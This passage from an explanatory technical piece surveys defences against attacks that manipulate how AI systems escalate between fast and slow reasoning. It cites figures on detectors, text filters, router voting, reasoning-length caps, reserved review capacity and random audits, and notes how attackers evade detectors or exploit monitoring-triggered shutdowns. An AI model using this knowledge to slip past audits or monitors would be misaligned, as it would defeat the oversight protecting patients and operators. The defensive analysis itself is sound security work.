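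Attacks that trigger hard braking are more dangerous. *ML-driven Malware that Targets AV Safety* (2020) describes an attack that makes a car perceive a nearby vehicle as moving into its lane, causing emergency braking that could injure passengers. Monitoring can create the same weakness. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) points out that if operators shut a system down whenever its calibration gets worse, an attacker can cause a shutdown by distorting its confidence.

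### Defences with measured results

Zhang and colleagues trained a separate detector to recognise manipulated requests before they reach the router. The detector reduced the share of attacks that succeeded in pushing easy questions to the strong model from 86–100% to zero. It took 0.009 seconds per request and wrongly flagged fewer than 2.5% of normal requests on average.

These figures need some caution because the test attacks were new examples of the same three methods used in training, and none were attacks that suppress escalation. When attackers had full access to the detector and designed their text to evade it, 26–32% of attacks succeeded. The detector also wrongly flagged about 4% of genuinely complex questions, the ones most likely to need slow reasoning. In a hospital with 500 complex orders a day, it would wrongly block about 20. Sending flagged orders to a pharmacist would be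 safer, but an attacker could then overwhelm the pharmacist by deliberately triggering the detector.

A second check helps only if it fails in different circumstances from the first. Zhang and colleagues had four routers vote on each request, and 99–100% of attacks still succeeded because the same text misled most of the routers. For drug orders, a fixed table of maximum doses would be a more independent check, since added text can't change it. The table would miss a wrong drug at a normal dose, so it can't replace the confidence score.

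Simple text filters have a worse trade-off. Sun and colleagues tested three on the headline system, at several levels of strictness.

| Filter | Attacks stopped | Normal headlines wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual characters, mildest setting | 4–16% | 2% |
| Unusual characters, strictest setting | 22–27% | 7% |
| Improbable wording, strictest setting | 59–63% | 25% |
| Unusually short tokens, strictest setting | 77–81% | 46% |

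Filtering out improbable wording also fails when attackers use natural sentences, as both Zhang and colleagues and Shafran and colleagues found. Cleaning up images did little better in Liu and colleagues' tests, where the system still escalated far more than normal even with compression, the best method. The confidence that a model states in words may be even harder to protect, since *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found most defences ineffective or counterproductive.

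A limit on reasoning length makes the worst case predictable. In *ReasoningBomb*, attacks on one model produced about 32,530 tokens with a standard deviation of only 351, because the responses were already close to the limit. At 64 tokens per second, that takes about 8.5 minutes, and a limit of 1,024 tokens would reduce it to 16 seconds. But the limit also cuts reasoning on legitimate cases, which lowered accuracy by about five percentage points at 1,024 tokens in the ThinkJev tests.

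### Defences that still need testing

The remaining defences are plausible, but the attack studies above don't measure how well they work.

A system should take its deadlines from trusted sources. For example, a car should calculate its deadline from its own speed and distance measurements, and a payment system should use the due date in a signed contract instead of one in an email. This protects against invented deadlines but not against attacks on the sensors. It can also cause delays when a person reports a real emergency that no sensor can detect, so the system needs a quick way to verify such reports.

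*Reserved capacity.* Suppose a review team can answer 10 requests a minute and normally receives 1 high-stakes request and 7 ordinary ones. By the earlier queueing formula, everyone waits 30 seconds on average. If the team reserves a quarter of its capacity for high-stakes requests, those take 40 seconds and ordinary ones take 2 minutes. Everyone waits longer on a normal day, but if an attacker doubles the ordinary requests, the shared queue grows without limit, while high-stakes requests in the reserved queue still take 40 seconds. Letting the reserved staff answer ordinary requests when their own queue is empty would reduce the delay on normal days. The system must also determine the stakes from something the sender can't change, such as the type of drug, or attackers will label everything high-stakes.

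With a graded fallback, a car can slow gently while it checks again, then brake hard only if the danger still seems real. Under the losses assumed earlier, each false alarm an attacker caused would then do a tenth of the harm. This works only if the car has time for the first stage. Choosing at random among several safe fallbacks would make the result harder for an attacker to plan around, but engineers would have to verify every option, and other drivers would find the car harder to predict.

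### What a random audit can find

An operator can also send a random share of confident answers to slow reasoning. Suppose a system gives a million confident answers, 1 in 1,000 is wrong, and the operator checks 2% of them. If slow reasoning always recognises a mistake, the 20,000 checks should reveal about 20 of the 1,000 errors and leave about 980 undetected.

The audit is therefore much better at measuring errors than at preventing them. The number found would usually vary by chance between 12 and 29, giving an estimated error rate of 0.6–1.5 per 1,000. If an attack tripled the error rate, the audit would find about 60 errors and the change would be obvious. But if each check took a pharmacist one minute, catching 20 errors would take about 333 hours. The checks would prevent none of these errors if they took place after nurses had given the drugs.

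Random checks can also protect a router that learns from its own past decisions. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) warns that such a router may have little data on how a stronger model would have handled the cases it sent to a weak one, and that attackers could exploit this gap to bias later training. Sending some cases to the stronger model at random would supply some of the missing comparisons.

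A random audit can still miss a small attack. If somebody manipulates ten orders, auditing 2% of orders has only an 18% chance of checking at least one of them. Auditing half of all opioid orders would raise that chance to 99.9% if all ten were for opioids, but would require many more checks. The system should select orders to audit at random after giving the fast answer, so that an attacker can't tell in advance which ones will go unchecked.
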